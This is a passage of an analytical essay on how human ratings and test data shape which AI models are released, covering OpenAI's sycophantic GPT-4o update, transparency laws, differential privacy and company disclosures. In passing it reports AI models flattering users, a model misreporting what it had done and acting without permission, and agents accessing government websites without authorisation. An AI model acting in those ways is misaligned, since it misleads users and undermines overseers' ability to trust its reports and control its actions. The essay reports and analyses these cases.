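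The weakest assumption is that nobody corrects the drift. OpenAI withdrew HH within days, and in August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. A company that cared only about retention would probably not have done this. Platformer described a huge backlash from users who had lost access to the older model. By October, the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and OpenAI let customers choose personalities such as "friendly" or "quirky".

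OpenAI nevertheless retired GPT-4o permanently in February 2026. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used it every day, many of them deeply attached to it. They were only 0.1% of users, so the company lost little by retiring it.

HH therefore supports one step of Paleka's argument, that users' return visits can help a flattering model win a test. No one yet knows whether many small tests have moved models in the same direction. Paleka proposes testing whether a model tries to retain users in ways that do not help them. Running this test on a long series of releases would show whether the behavior has increased.

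### What OpenAI changed

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It would block a launch based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even if A/B tests looked good. Until then, OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. Under the new rule, the Model Behavior team's doubts could have stopped HH.

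The company also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. It had said in its first statement that it would change how it collects and uses feedback, giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists sycophancy and personality among the things the company evaluates, so it appears to have closed that gap in testing.

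OpenAI kept training on users' reactions. In December 2025, as competition from Google grew, Altman ordered staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues reported that he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from its popularity. If OpenAI trains more heavily on user signals, it will need an independent check before launch even more, because good A/B test results will be weaker evidence that a model isn't flattering users.

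OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a clear sign that behaviour can now block a launch. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the company had planned to launch it in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without asking the user's permission. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar". Zeff described the release as cancelled, while Beaumont described it as delayed.

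This partly fits the promise. OpenAI's researchers raised concerns about deception, which had rarely blocked launches before, and the company gave up a more capable model as a result. But GPT-6.1 Astra had done badly on alignment tests, so OpenAI had numbers to justify its decision. With HH, the numbers were good and only the experts' impressions were bad. If OpenAI stopped a launch because of bad expert impressions despite good numbers, that would be much stronger evidence that it had changed how it decides.

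OpenAI may also have judged the model by a stricter standard than it would apply to a routine change in ChatGPT's personality, because the circumstances were unusual. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement.

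### What other companies disclose

Lambert considers OpenAI's four kinds of check to be standard industry practice, and expects people to cite the post-mortem as one of the best descriptions of how such launch decisions work. Google, Anthropic and Meta have revealed parts of the same process. In its first technical report on Gemini, Google mentions using human evaluation to choose among models. Its spokespeople leave out this indirect influence when they say that ratings do not directly affect its models.

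Anthropic has confirmed that it uses human review to improve its models. This is a broader admission than Google's, but Anthropic did not distinguish the reviews it trains on from those that only inform a launch. For Meta, the best evidence is the outside study of its private Llama 4 variants on Arena.

These disclosures show that companies consider human judgments before release, but not what a company does when two kinds of judgment conflict. OpenAI revealed how it had handled such a conflict over HH only after a public failure. A reader who had seen only the good A/B results would not have known that the company's specialists had doubts.

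### Public judgments and the Model Spec

The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but OpenAI still launched HH, so a written rule has little effect if no launch test checks for it. OpenAI says that it trains its models towards the Spec and evaluates them against it, and that the text usually describes behaviour the company expects to achieve within about three months. Changing the text can therefore change later models. In August 2025, OpenAI published an experiment in using people's judgments to revise the Spec.

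For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, to rank possible answers to prompts on subjects where people's values differ and to explain their choices. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those a reasoning model produced by applying OpenAI's Model Spec, most closely on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

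OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, wrote possible changes to the Spec, and had the ranking model apply each new version. It kept the changes that brought the rankings closer to people's own. Human ratings were used here to select the wording of a rule rather than a chatbot. In the second, a researcher read the participants' judgments and proposed changes, and a reasoning model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported those changes. The researcher noticed subtler concerns, such as how a chatbot should respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but this method would be hard to use with many more participants.

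One change OpenAI adopted concerned political persuasion. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it did not manipulate people by exploiting the characteristics of an individual or group. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces the new wording, which allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whether or not it concerns a specific politician, party or campaign. The new text makes clear that a model can write a speech supporting a named candidate, which it might have declined to do under the old text because such a speech did not seem "general".

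OpenAI did not adopt every popular proposal. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) notes that many participants wanted the chatbot to write political messages tailored to particular people, which the company rejected because of the risk of mass manipulation. Many also supported erotica for adults, which OpenAI said matched its existing intentions but needed more work on safeguards. By November 2025 the company was planning to allow it, but little of that decision can be attributed to the participants because OpenAI was already inclined to do so.

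The public judgments helped OpenAI find unclear passages and propose new wording, but its staff chose the prompts, interpreted the results and made the final decisions. The company did not ask participants whether the proposed rules matched what they had meant. Earlier human judgments also affected the results, because OpenAI had trained its ranking model on data related to human preferences. That training probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec, and therefore which of the participants' choices counted as disagreements.

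OpenAI also released the participants' responses as a public dataset for other researchers. Anyone can now use the rankings in it to train a model, including in ways the participants did not foresee.

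## How laws and privacy theory treat data used only for testing

Laws that require AI companies to describe their training data must specify whether testing counts as training. A California law includes testing in its definition of training, while the European Union defines the two separately. Privacy researchers have shown mathematically that choosing a model by its scores on private data can reveal something about that data, even if no algorithm was trained on it.

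### California's definition of training

Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used to train each system released to Californians since 2022. The law's definition of training is unusually broad and "includes testing, validating, or fine tuning by the developer", according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024). A company that uses its ratings only for testing may therefore still have to include them in this summary.

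The summary must cover twelve items:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose, and how the developer cleaned or modified them
- the number and types of data points
- whether the datasets contain copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate consumer information
- when the developer collected the data and first used it
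- whether the developer used artificially generated data

For labelled data, the types of data points are the types of labels. The cooking company would presumably have to disclose that it had about 900 scores from 1 to 5. It could argue that only its 300 questions are test data and that the scores are results of the test, because the statute does not mention ratings or define testing. But the company could not have compared its models without the scores, so they are hard to exclude from the data it used for testing.

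Companies' posted summaries do little to clarify this. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is about a page long and does not mention testing, evaluation data or ratings. Its list of sources includes information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate", which may or may not cover raters' judgments. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) describes the datasets it used to "train and develop" its models, a phrase broad enough to include test data.

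Johnston reports in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Anthropic's summary lists "human preference data" as one of four types of data. The term could cover preferences used to train a reward model, preferences used to compare finished models, or both. Johnston considers parts of the summary vague enough to break the law, and an AI detector classified all of it as machine-written, but he still thinks it may be the best of the companies' summaries. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expected other developers to model their summaries on those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so later summaries may also be vague.

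Outsiders can hardly check any of this. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that the statistics AB 2013 requires are too general to verify with access only to the model. Evaluation data would be even harder to verify. Researchers can sometimes detect training text by getting a model to complete passages it has memorised, but this doesn't work for test questions the model never trained on. Only the company's own records would show which ratings it used to pick a model.

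### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to stop California from enforcing the law. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argued that AB 2013 takes trade secrets without compensation, compels speech, and is too vague to follow. Part of the complaint about vagueness concerned testing. The law requires documentation of data that developers use to "train" a system, but also a summary of the datasets used in its "development". xAI argued that far fewer datasets go into training than into development, even with testing counted as training, so developers could not tell which ones to describe.

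The motion also describes how xAI's engineers adjusted different aspects of a base model's code, then tested the variations on specially prepared datasets to find out which worked best. Under California's definition, the data used in those tests are training data, whether or not any parameters were fitted to them.

xAI argued that test results are more useful to consumers than a list of datasets, because consumers care about how a model performs. That is probably true of most people choosing a chatbot. But they cannot learn from a published score whose judgments the company relied on when it chose the model.

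In early March 2026 a federal district court refused xAI's request to block California's AI training-transparency law while the case continues. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the court criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" and found that the company had not shown it was likely to win. PPC Land reported that the court accepted xAI's right to sue, because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it, but found its trade secrets claim too abstract.

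That ruling did not finally decide whether the law is constitutional. The case went to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Knight Institute, which works on free speech, filed a brief there on 22 July supporting greater transparency and urging the court to uphold the ruling on xAI's free speech claim (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

### Three kinds of data in EU law

The EU's AI Act separates what California combines. Article 3 contains these definitions, in paraphrase:

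- **Training data** are data for fitting a system's learnable parameters.
- **Validation data** are data for evaluating a trained system and for tuning its non-learnable parameters and its learning process, for example to prevent overfitting.
- **Testing data** are data for an independent evaluation that confirms the system's expected performance before it goes on the market or into service.

The definition of validation data covers much of the indirect influence that ratings have, because engineers who use scores to choose training settings or decide what to change next are tuning the learning process. The same ratings can also change category. The cooking company's scores would have been testing data if it had only wanted to confirm that a finished model worked, but they became validation data once its engineers used the low scores to plan the next round of fine-tuning.

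Providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), this summary covers every stage of training, from pretraining to alignment and fine-tuning, but does not have to include anything about validation or testing data.

The Commission's reasoning about documents that a model looks up while answering a question suggests why. A provider need not describe these documents unless the model learns from them, because the Act refers only to "training". The Commission concedes in a footnote that they may significantly influence what the model produces. The same is true of ratings used to choose which model people get.

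Ratings belong in the summary if a company trains on them. The template has a section for other sources, such as datasets labelled by people the provider commissioned and human-generated data for reinforcement learning. If the cooking company offered a general-purpose model and later trained it further on old test scores, it might have to update its summary. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules in August 2026, and providers that break them risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

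OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) follows the template. It mentions evaluation once, as one of several purposes for which other models may generate artificial examples. OpenAI also discloses that its vendors create data to improve the models and that it may train on people's use of ChatGPT, depending on their settings. OpenAI does not explain in the summary whether it used ratings to help choose the released version, and the template does not require it to.

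EU regulators can learn more about test data than the public can. Annex XI of the AI Act requires most providers of general-purpose models to document the data they used for training, testing and validation, where applicable, and to give the AI Office this documentation on request. The Act does not require them to describe test data in the public summary.

### The order against Everalbum

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required more than disclosure from Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data* (Singer and Goodyear, 2021) reports that the FTC accused the company of misrepresenting its privacy practices. In May 2021 the agency approved an order that made Everalbum destroy models it had built from users' photos without permission.

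The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* applies to any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from the app's users. It does not mention testing or selection. Another part requires the company to get users' consent before using such information to "train, develop, or alter" a face recognition model. Since the list includes both "train" and "develop", developing a model presumably involves more than training it.

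If engineers test a model on users' photos, find that it fails on dark images and redesign it, they have plainly used the photos to develop the new version. If they train five models on other data and use the photos only to pick the best, it is less clear that they have used the photos for development. Choosing a model is part of making the product, and the phrase "in part" is broad, so the photos may count as used. But every model was finished before the test and would have the same parameters if the photos had never existed.

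Deleting a model also makes less sense as a remedy when a company used forbidden photos only to choose among candidate models, because it could repeat the choice with other photos and might end up with the same model. Deletion is drastic but effective when the company trained on the photos, since their effect is hard to remove from the parameters.

Everalbum would probably have needed consent for such a test anyway. A face recognition program usually turns each face into a list of numbers, called a face embedding, and the order separately requires consent before the company creates one. Testing the program on users' photos without their consent would therefore break the order even if the test did not count as development. But the order would require the company to delete the embeddings, not necessarily the model.

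The order is a settlement that binds only Everalbum, which neither admitted nor denied most of the allegations. It shows what wording the FTC was willing to use, but a court might read the same words more narrowly in a dispute about selection.

### How differential privacy measures use

Differential privacy measures how much a released result can depend on one person's data, so it applies whether or not choosing a model counts as part of developing it. The reusable holdout set described earlier relies on the same idea.

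Suppose researchers ask cooks whether they have ever served undercooked chicken. Each cook secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, the cook answers truthfully. If it lands tails, the cook flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A cook who has served undercooked chicken says "yes" with probability 3/4, and one who has not says "yes" with probability 1/4. A "yes" proves little about any one cook, but the researchers can still estimate how common the mistake is.

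In general, a procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P[M(D') \in S]$$

for every set $S$ of possible results and any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data. In the survey, changing one cook's history makes an answer at most three times as likely, so $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, or about 1.1. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy.

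Choosing a model by its exact scores fails this definition. Suppose 301 raters vote between Models B and C, and the first 300 split evenly. The last vote decides which model the company releases, so anyone who knows the other 300 can infer it from the release. The choice between two models carries at most one bit of information, but here the whole bit is about one person. No finite $\varepsilon$ applies, because changing that person's vote makes a certain result impossible.

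A company choosing among finished models can limit what its choice reveals about any one person's data by adding random noise to each model's score and announcing only which noisy score is highest. If one person's data can change each score by at most $\Delta$, noise from a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked bell shape) with scale $2\Delta/\varepsilon$ is enough to guarantee $\varepsilon$-differential privacy. The guarantee stays the same however many models the company compares.

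In the cooking example, a single rating from 1 to 5 can change an average over 300 questions by at most 4/300, or about 0.013 points. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise has a scale of about 0.027 points. Model B's average was 0.2 points higher than Model C's, so the noise would put C ahead about once in 760 tries. The noise must be much larger if the company wants to protect a rater's whole contribution. If each rater judged 30 of every model's answers, one person could move an average by 0.4 points, and the necessary noise would put C ahead about 44% of the time. The company would need many more raters to protect each of them and still choose reliably.

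### Choosing among privately trained models

Selection becomes more complicated if the candidates were also trained on private data. Training algorithms can add noise at each step to make a run $\varepsilon$-differentially private, but engineers usually try several settings and keep the best result, and the privacy losses from those runs can add up.

Suppose each run either succeeds or fails, and one person's data raises the probability of failure from $e^{-\varepsilon}b$ to $b$. If the company makes $k$ runs and releases the best, it releases a failure only if every run fails. The probability of this is $b^k$ with the person's data and $e^{-k\varepsilon}b^k$ without it, so the ratio is $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With ten runs and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the person's data could make a released failure about 148 times as likely.

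Liu and Talwar (2019) showed in *Private Selection from Private Candidates* that making the number of runs random keeps this loss small. After each run, the search stops with probability $\gamma$, so it takes $1/\gamma$ runs on average. The company then releases the best result and keeps the number of runs secret. A poor result is now much weaker evidence about anyone's data, because the search may have stopped early.

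The whole search is $3\varepsilon$-differentially private, and the proof is short if no two results tie. Let $q(y)$ be the density with which one run produces result $y$, including its score, and let $F(y)$ be the probability that a run scores lower. The density with which $y$ wins the search is

$$p(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma(1-\gamma)^{k-1} \, k \, q(y) \, F(y)^{k-1} = \frac{\gamma \, q(y)}{\bigl(1 - (1-\gamma)F(y)\bigr)^2}.$$

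Changing one person's data can multiply $q(y)$ by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The expression in brackets equals $\gamma + (1-\gamma)(1-F(y))$. Since $1-F(y)$ is the probability that a run scores at least as well as $y$, both it and the whole bracket also change by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. The squared bracket therefore changes by at most $e^{2\varepsilon}$, and multiplying this by the factor for $q(y)$ gives $e^{3\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, that is about 4.5, whether the average number of runs in the search is ten or a thousand.

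Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, showed that a chosen setting can leak information. In a simple classifier, one unusual training example can change which setting works best, so someone who sees only the setting may be able to infer that the example was in the data. They extended Liu and Talwar's method to other ways of randomizing the number of runs. One distribution removes the square in the formula above and lowers the privacy loss to $2\varepsilon$, or a factor of about 2.7 in the example. They also proved bounds for Rényi differential privacy, a variant that suits the usual methods of private training because it averages over possible results instead of considering only the worst. They concluded that tuning leaks only a modest amount if every run is private.

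Both results protect only data that each run already handles privately. Liu and Talwar's theorem can cover training data, evaluation data or both, provided that the model and its score together meet the definition for that data. Papernot and Steinke focused mainly on protecting training data. If a company trains privately on users' chats but scores the models on exact human ratings, the theorems limit what the release reveals about the chats, but they don't protect the raters unless the company also adds noise to the scores.

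Even a strong guarantee for each rater does not limit the influence of tastes that raters share, such as a liking for flattery.

### What each approach counts as use

The table lists four things the cooking company might do with its ratings and shows whether each approach would count them. It assumes that each law applies to the company and that the ratings are part of its test data.

| Approach | Only measuring a model | Choosing which model to release | Planning the next model | Training on the ratings |
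|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU public summary | No | No | No, but new training examples count | Yes |
| EU documentation for regulators | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wording of the Everalbum order | Probably not | Unclear | Probably | Yes |
| Differential privacy | Only if the company releases the result | Yes | Yes, once the company releases the next model | Yes |

California's definition of training data is the broadest, but readers of a summary that lists ratings as training data could not tell whether an algorithm learned from them. The EU's definitions make that distinction, although its public summary leaves out model selection.

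Differential privacy can quantify the influence of one person's data, but only if the company builds the protection into the whole process. If engineers see only noisy results, nothing they do with them, including redesigning the model or rewriting the rater guidelines, can weaken the guarantee. As with the reusable holdout set, the guarantee no longer holds once engineers read the rated answers directly.

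## What a claim of no direct influence should say

Google's wording about raters comes from Search. In *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better*, Sullivan (2020) told website owners that a rating "does not directly impact how this page or site ranks", and that ratings in aggregate help Google measure how well its systems work. Google's spokespeople kept most of this wording when they answered questions about Gemini in 2024 and 2025, but they replaced the reference to a page or site with "our algorithms", and later with "our algorithms or models", so the statement now covered the whole system rather than one website.

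In the same post, Sullivan, Google's public liaison for Search, wrote that tests with raters had helped Google make more than 3,600 improvements to its search algorithms in 2019, so he was not claiming that ratings have no effect on the system.

### Four possible meanings

The Gemini statement could mean any of four things, and a company could truthfully claim some of them but not others.

| Possible meaning | Evidence that would settle it | Google Search | Gemini |
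|---|---|---|---|
| No single rating changes a single answer | Remove one rating and repeat the process | True, or very nearly | Almost certainly true |
| No algorithm has computed parameters from the ratings | Complete records of the data used in training, including for reward models and automatic raters | False | Unknown |
| No choice of model depended on the ratings | Launch documents and the scores that managers saw | False | Very doubtful |
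| Nobody will train on the ratings later | Binding rules on storage and deletion, followed by later training records | False in the past | Unknown |

A claim of no direct influence could mean that no single rating changes any one answer. This meaning is the easiest to defend and the least informative, because a company could say it even if it trained on every rating it collected. If the company fits a reward model to a million comparisons, removing one will hardly affect anything the chatbot writes.

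An auditor could disprove a claim that no algorithm has learned from the ratings by finding one training record that lists them, but would have to check every dataset to prove it. Evidence from the antitrust trial disproves the claim for Google Search by showing that Google trains several of its ranking models on raters' scores.

The evidence for Gemini is suggestive. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, which draws on WIRED's reporting, lists the use of raters to train Google's AI among the main allegations against the contractor GlobalLogic. According to Business Standard, internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was training a Google AI system that could take over the raters' work. Google has not explained whether it uses that system's scores as rewards. If it does, the raters' judgments help to train Gemini too.

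Google could truthfully claim that no choice of model depended on the ratings only if it kept the results from everyone who approves launches. It is hard to believe that a company would do this while paying thousands of people to produce the ratings. Google's first technical report on Gemini also mentions human evaluation as a way to select models. The report doesn't identify the raters, so it doesn't prove that Google used GlobalLogic's ratings to decide on a launch. Google might use those ratings only to monitor models after release, but they could still affect its choice of the next model.

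When a company promises not to train on evaluation data in the future, nobody can verify the promise at the time. Outsiders can only check whether the company has made it hard to break, for example by setting a fixed deletion date. Google's statements about Gemini are in the present tense and contain no such promise.

### Would different ratings have led to a different model?

A company could avoid the word "directly" by saying whether it would have released a different model if the ratings had been different. This is what people usually mean by influence. A referee who never touches the ball still influences a football match if another decision would have changed the result. Likewise, a rater who asks whether her work affects Gemini wants to know whether it makes a difference, not whether the model was trained on her ratings.

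Differential privacy asks a similar question about one person's data. Here the company changes the ratings as a whole. If it has a written rule for choosing a model, it can estimate the answer from ratings it already holds:

1. Draw 300 questions at random from the 300 in the test, putting each one back before the next draw. Some questions will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Average each candidate's ratings on the questions drawn.
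3. Apply the launch rule and note which model wins.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times.

Statisticians call this method the bootstrap. If $m$ is the model that the company released and $m_r$ the winner of rerun $r$, the share of $R$ reruns that would have changed the release is

$$I = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \mathbf{1}[m_r \neq m],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the models differ and 0 if they are the same.

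Take the cooking company's next launch, with candidates D, E and F. Suppose that D averages 4.02, E 4.16 and F 4.13, and that the company releases the highest scorer. E wins by 0.03 points. If each model's score varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.7, independently of the other models' scores, then E's lead over F has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{2} \times \frac{0.7}{\sqrt{300}} \approx 0.057,$$

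which is almost twice the lead itself. In 1,000 reruns, E would win about 697 times, F about 301 times and D about twice, so $I$ is about 30%.

Even this is a little too low, because the reruns treat E's measured lead as its true lead. If the company had no other reason to prefer either model, a new set of questions and ratings would put F ahead of E about 36% of the time. The result also depends on which other models could be released. If F had failed a safety test, leaving only D and E, fewer than one rerun in a hundred would have changed which model was released.

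The ratings can have a large influence even when $I$ is low. If E had won by 0.3 points, almost every rerun would have chosen it again, but the ratings would still have decided the launch, just as votes decide a landslide election. Resampling shows only how much the choice depended on luck, so the company should also rerun the rule in two other ways.

It can remove the ratings altogether. Suppose that without them it would have released D, the cheapest model to run. Then the ratings changed the release from D to E, regardless of E's margin over F.

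It can also change the raters' tastes. Suppose E's answers average 280 words and the other models' average 200. If the raters' reward for each extra 100 words fell by 0.04 points, E would lose 0.032 points relative to F, and F would win. A slightly different sentence about length in the rating guidelines could therefore have changed which model the public got. Resampling the old ratings would never show this, because those ratings all reflect the same tastes.

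### Where the test falls short

Many companies have no written launch rule that could be rerun on resampled scores. When OpenAI launched HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, its managers weighed good test results against some experts' doubts, and no formula can reproduce that judgment. A company could write down its rule before it sees the scores, or it could show managers the real score sheet mixed in with several resampled ones, without telling them which is which, and ask them to choose a model from each.

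A more serious problem is that the reruns use the same candidates. D, E and F all explain their advice at length because the cooking company's engineers had read the low ratings of an earlier, briefer model. The company will release a chatty model no matter how it resamples the latest ratings. To estimate the effect of the earlier ratings, it would have to repeat the development starting from different ones. That may be affordable for small models, but is unlikely to be for a company's largest.

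The test can also miss influence when two measures agree. Suppose the company releases a model if either the raters or the users in an A/B test prefer it, and both prefer E. Changing only the ratings or only the A/B results would not stop E's release, so neither seems to matter, although together they decided it. The company would need to change both at once to see their influence.

And a high $I$ may be unimportant. If E and F give nearly identical answers, the ratings could easily have changed which one the company released without users noticing.

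### OpenAI's promise about FrontierMath

Two other AI companies have given more specific assurances than Google's, though about other kinds of data. One concerns FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI created to test AI models. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its model o3 had solved slightly more than 25% of them. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's funding of the test became known only after this announcement.

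Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, but Epoch was still finalising a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions it would keep to itself. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, wrote in January 2025 that there was also "a verbal agreement" not to use the material to train models.

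Several people who replied to him under the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* thought this missed the main issue. One pointed out that OpenAI could keep the problems out of its training data and still use them during development to check that successive versions were improving. Another argued that a score for a finished model mostly measures a developer's progress, whereas frequent tests of small models and intermediate versions help the developer progress faster. OpenAI could run such tests whenever it liked, and had already tested o3 on the problems in-house, according to Epoch's lead mathematician.

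OpenAI separately denied using FrontierMath data at all to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor o1. That denial is much broader than the verbal agreement, but it covers only those two models.

People also disagree about how useful such a test is to a developer. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* doubted that access had given OpenAI much of an advantage, since with a little more time it could have hired mathematicians itself. Another asked why OpenAI couldn't set aside some of its own training problems as a test. If the commenters are right, OpenAI would have built much the same models without FrontierMath, and by the counterfactual test the problems had little influence.

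The holdout set is only a limited check on the promise. If a model's true accuracy is about 25% on both parts, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 13 points between its scores on the 250 problems and the 50 held out. Only a larger gap would be good evidence that OpenAI had trained on the solutions it could see. If OpenAI had instead used the problems to find better training methods, the model would probably improve on both parts, and there might be no gap.

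### Anthropic's statement about user transcripts

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running on its model Claude had searched the DNA of bacterial viruses and found an unknown enzyme system. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, replied that his team had been sharing its work with Claude and that the finding matched it. He had studied the enzymes for four years without publishing his results. He wanted to know whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or with some help from his team's work, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026).

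Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that the company's molecular biology team had no access to them. The denial of access is more useful than the denial of training, because people cannot choose a model, plan an experiment or rewrite a target using data they have never seen. An auditor can also check permissions and access logs more easily than an engineer's intentions.

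Anthropic's announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), describes a single team that does everything from training Claude in biology to running laboratory experiments. If this is the team that had no access to Mestre's conversations, the people who teach Claude biology could not have drawn on them. The statement about access does not cover anyone else at Anthropic.

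The denial of training is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), a help page from March, says the company will use consumers' chats to improve its models if they allow it, and may use chats flagged for safety review to train models for its safety team. When a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years. The page covers only consumer accounts, and Anthropic refers business customers to another page. Anthropic may have meant only the model that ran the enzyme search, or only accounts like those of Mestre's team. It could have removed the doubt by specifying which models and accounts it meant.

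The table compares the two assurances along the four routes by which evaluation data can influence a model.

| Route | Verbal agreement on FrontierMath | Anthropic's statement on transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | Not covered | Covered for the biology team only |
| Steering the next experiment | Not covered | Covered for the biology team only |
| Rewriting the targets | Not covered | Covered for the biology team only |
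| Training on the data | Covered, including in future | Covered for the past, not the future |

### A short disclosure

A company could replace "not directly" with five facts:

- how many candidates the raters compared
- how much weight their ratings had in the launch decision, and how often resampled ratings would have changed it
- how many rounds of testing there were, and whether engineers read the rated answers between rounds
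- whether anyone has trained a model on the ratings or may do so later
- who wrote the rating guidelines, and whether they changed during testing

For Gemini, the result might read as follows. The whole statement is invented, including the values in italics, and Google has published no such figures.

> Raters compared *six* new versions of this model in each of *four* rounds of testing. Their ratings made up *40%* of the score we used to choose between versions. When we resampled the final ratings, a different version won in *18%* of reruns, and without any ratings we would have released *a different version*. Between rounds, our engineers read low-rated answers and changed the training data. We have not trained any model, including reward models and automatic raters, on these ratings, and we will delete them by *March 2028*. *Our own staff* wrote the rating guidelines and changed them *twice*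 during testing.

This statement is about a hundred words long, and a reader can use it to estimate the effect of selection. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation for repeated selection, four rounds with six candidates each would raise flattery by about 1.5 standard deviations. Google's actual statement doesn't give enough information for even this rough estimate.

It matters who wrote the guidelines because a preference written into them affects every rating, while raters' random mistakes largely cancel out. OpenAI told its contractors to look for responses that sounded "appropriately warm". If a warmer model then wins, the preference for warmth is at least partly OpenAI's, so attributing the result to the raters would be misleading.

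### Objections

A company should disclose the influence of ratings, even though nobody expects it to disclose a broken server or an engineer's bad mood, which might also change which model it releases. Such accidents are no more likely to lead to a flattering model than a blunt one, so their effects do not add up over many launches. Ratings shift decisions in a consistent direction, and the company pays for them because it wants them to inform those decisions. It can also measure their effect with the reruns described above.

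Companies have a better case for secrecy, because competitors could learn something about how a company works and what it spends from the number of candidates. Publishing a range would reveal less and still be informative. With five to ten candidates, a trait that correlates at 0.3 with the score rises by 0.35 to 0.46 standard deviations, which is precise enough for most purposes. The company could keep the prompts, individual ratings and rejected models private, and give exact figures only to an auditor or regulator.

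The company could also game the disclosure. If an automatic rater compared a hundred versions and passed only the best six on to people, "six candidates" would be true but misleading. The count should therefore include every version that anyone or anything scored in order to choose between them. A stated weight can also mislead, because ratings that make up only 10% of a score will decide the launch whenever the other 90% is nearly tied. So the disclosure should include the results of the reruns, under a rule that the company fixed before it saw the scores. Outsiders would still have to trust the company's records unless an auditor had inspected them.

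Finally, Google's original sentence is both true and useful for Search. The owner of a recipe site wants to know whether one harsh rater can push the site down the results. Sullivan rightly said no, because people could never rate hundreds of billions of constantly changing pages. Google should keep telling site owners this. But Gemini has no equivalent of the site owner. The people asking about it are mostly raters, journalists and users, and they want to know about the model as a whole, which a denial of "direct" influence doesn't address.

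### What is at stake

Raters have used their influence on Google's products as an argument for better pay. In the letter that the Alphabet Workers Union published, GlobalLogic's raters cited their own survey, which found average wages of $17.47 an hour for generalists and $21.85 for the more specialised super raters. Influence alone does not determine a fair wage, but it does make the quality of the work more important. The raters warned that colleagues were turning down jobs as editors and reviewers because the pay was too low. Having fewer reviewers could leave more mistakes uncorrected, and if the ratings help to choose the next Gemini, those mistakes can affect everyone who uses it.

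Raters also have an interest in knowing about later reuse of their ratings, because people who agree to test a chatbot may not have agreed to train the system that will take over their job.

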